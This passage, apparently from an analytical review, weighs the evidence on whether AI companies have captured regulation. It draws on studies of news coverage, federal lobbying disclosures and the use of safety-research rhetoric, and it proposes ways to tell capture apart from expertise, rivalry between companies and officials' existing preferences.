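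The team found 249 instances of the 27 patterns. The most common group involved shaping public debate and knowledge, for example by exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks. The second most common was "elusion of law", the researchers' term for a group that includes ignoring or stretching existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Among the arguments that accompanied these patterns, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

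These frequencies depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but in 3% of the Reuters reports. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Before the two readers discussed their choices, they had picked exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no patterns in common for 35.

Some of the patterns, such as companies breaking copyright law, have little to do with changing the wording of a law. Another pattern, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat an industry's position. An official may have held that view before any company expressed it, so a researcher who applies the label can end up assuming the influence they need to prove.

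A sample of news articles can show which kinds of influence reporters describe, but not what a law would have said without a company's request. Reporters often miss private meetings and failed requests, and several articles may describe the same event. To test whether requests changed laws, the researchers would have had to follow particular requests to their outcomes, including those that failed.

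Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence of causal effects on regulation. They still call capture an emergency, but they base that judgement on the wider literature they cite, not on their count. Some of that literature is less reliable than the drafts of the EU code of practice it describes. Citing a 2025 commentary, they write that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. This fits the third draft better than the final code, which restored some of those protections.

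### What lobbying records show

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying forms for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The number of organisations that employed them rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period.

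The US Chamber of Commerce had the most such lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the top seven and had at most 45 each. Many of these lobbyists work for companies that don't build frontier models. The tax-software company Intuit, for example, had 51, more than Amazon. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

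These figures count people. The federal forms also give amounts of money, but a company reports one quarterly total for all its lobbying and does not divide it by subject. Meta's total, for instance, covers privacy and competition law as well as AI. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to a figure for AI lobbying, but they combine safety rules with subjects such as energy and copyright.

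The forms show even less about what a company asked for. The company, or the firm it hires, chooses a broad issue such as taxes or defence from a list and describes the details in a free-text box. AI is not on the list, so Tanglis and O'Grady had to search the descriptions. An entry may name a bill, but the filer doesn't have to say whether the company supports the bill or attach any text the company proposed. A company that wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws could file the same entry as one that wanted a strict federal standard.

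Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their count doesn't establish this, because companies also hire lobbyists in response to bills. The number of lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI prominent and Congress was holding hearings on it. The count also includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, but misses a data-centre lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure". It leaves out lobbying of state governments, which federal forms do not cover.

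A company's public position may also differ from what its lobbyists say. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of companies' positions on AI bills, suggests the same, but it draws only on public information. If this is right, studies of letters and testimony understate the industry's opposition.

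### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research to hold off binding rules. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software, which developers designed to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge think technical work can help a company escape an existing law or influence a future one. Encryption, for example, may let a company argue that privacy law no longer covers the data it shares.

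Their argument about safety tests has three steps:

1. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to detect when a model becomes dangerous. This makes a voluntary promise to act on the results look sufficient.
2. They also describe the science of testing as immature, which makes binding rules look premature.
3. They fund more research and work with government testing institutes. This makes the tests more credible and keeps officials' attention on voluntary measures.

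Yew and Judge quote a 2023 comment in which OpenAI called methods for evaluating risks "nascent", and a letter about SB 1047 in which Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A safety test can protect people and also help its developer avoid regulation, and Yew and Judge do not claim that such tests are useless.

One reply is that the industry's toughest opponents of regulation rarely use safety language and don't need safety research to fight a bill. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* points to heavy lobbying against AI rules by IBM, Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called "trust and safety" an enemy.

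In the letter that Yew and Judge quote, Amodei also judged that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so he was using the immaturity of the science to argue for a flexible law, not for purely voluntary promises. Anthropic has since asked for mandatory tests, and California and Illinois have turned companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, the opposite of what Yew and Judge feared.

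Anthropic's conduct also partly supports Yew and Judge's argument. Its 2024 requests would have weakened the enforcement of SB 1047, and its leaked draft bill of 2026 would have let evaluators certify themselves. Companies can use safety language while asking for weaker oversight, so officials should judge the request rather than the language. But Yew and Judge don't trace a change in any law to a company's statements about immature science. The clearest outcome they cite is the EU AI Act's partial exemption for open-source software. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave such software out of the Act, but many other groups also wanted an exemption.

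### Four explanations for the same result

Capture is only one possible explanation when a law resembles what a company requested. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues for it by comparing two events of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and the AI Now Institute regards these agreements as proof that the government had let industry expertise lead. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill covered only a few very large models. On this view, companies accept oversight they can control and resist the rest. The contrast is real, but Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 doesn't fit this explanation well.

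Legislators may instead have followed a company because it was right about something they could not easily learn themselves. In their study of public comments, Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Businesses can often supply these, but officials may be unable to check what AI companies submit, because the companies control access to their own models and test results.

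A third possibility is that companies' demands cancel one another out. Anthropic and Nvidia made opposite requests on chip exports, and developers disagreed about open models and compulsory testing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI also threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, schools and the health-care industry, which gives them a reason to influence a regulator too. But when AI companies agree, their rivalry does little to limit their influence. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". A compromise between two companies may also ignore everyone else's interests.

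Finally, legislators may quote a company because it supports what they already wanted. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers have given up safeguards because they fear that a rival country will dominate AI. An official with that fear needs no persuading to oppose a strict rule. This explanation fits much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but it doesn't explain where the fear came from. Companies have warned officials about China for years, so an official's existing preference may result from earlier lobbying. The study of the Senate's AI hearings had the same problem.

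### Evidence that could separate them

More than one explanation can be true of the same clause, but they predict different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A rule becomes weaker after a company's request, against independent advice | People with no stake in the company wanted the same change |
| Useful expertise | Officials checked the company's information, and also used it where it led to stricter rules | Officials accepted claims that no outsider could check |
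| Rivalry | Companies win less often when other companies oppose them | One company keeps winning despite such opposition |
| Existing preference | Earlier drafts, speeches or emails already contain the idea | The official had argued for the opposite before hearing from the company |

Dated drafts are the best evidence of whose wording came first, as with the reasonable care clause in SB 1047. They can't show whether that clause resulted from regulatory capture or good advice, because Anthropic's words would appear in the bill either way. Someone would also have to judge the clause's effect, for example by asking independent lawyers whether it made developers more careful.

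Meeting records can show what happened between drafts if they include the date, the people present and any text a company handed over. The European Commission released such records on OpenAI's lobbying, while the California Senate withheld correspondence about SB 53.

Failed requests matter as much as successful ones, because a list of successes alone makes any company look powerful. A researcher could compare the requests in Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 that the legislature accepted with those it refused. Anthropic's influence was probably small if the legislature accepted only changes that academics or start-ups also wanted, but if it accepted changes that nobody else had requested, Anthropic probably caused them. Tran and colleagues cite large studies of public comments that include failed requests, and these found at best a weak link between commenters' requests and the final rules.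 Those studies concern agencies' rules, however, and companies may have more success with legislators.

Evidence that an official changed position is rarer. Trump's account of bargaining with Huang over Nvidia's H20 revenue is valuable because it includes his own position before and after the conversation.

All these methods work best once somebody has written a proposal. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines how officials understand the problem. Researchers studying that period have no draft to compare and often no formal request, so they would need officials' notes and emails from the months before the first draft.
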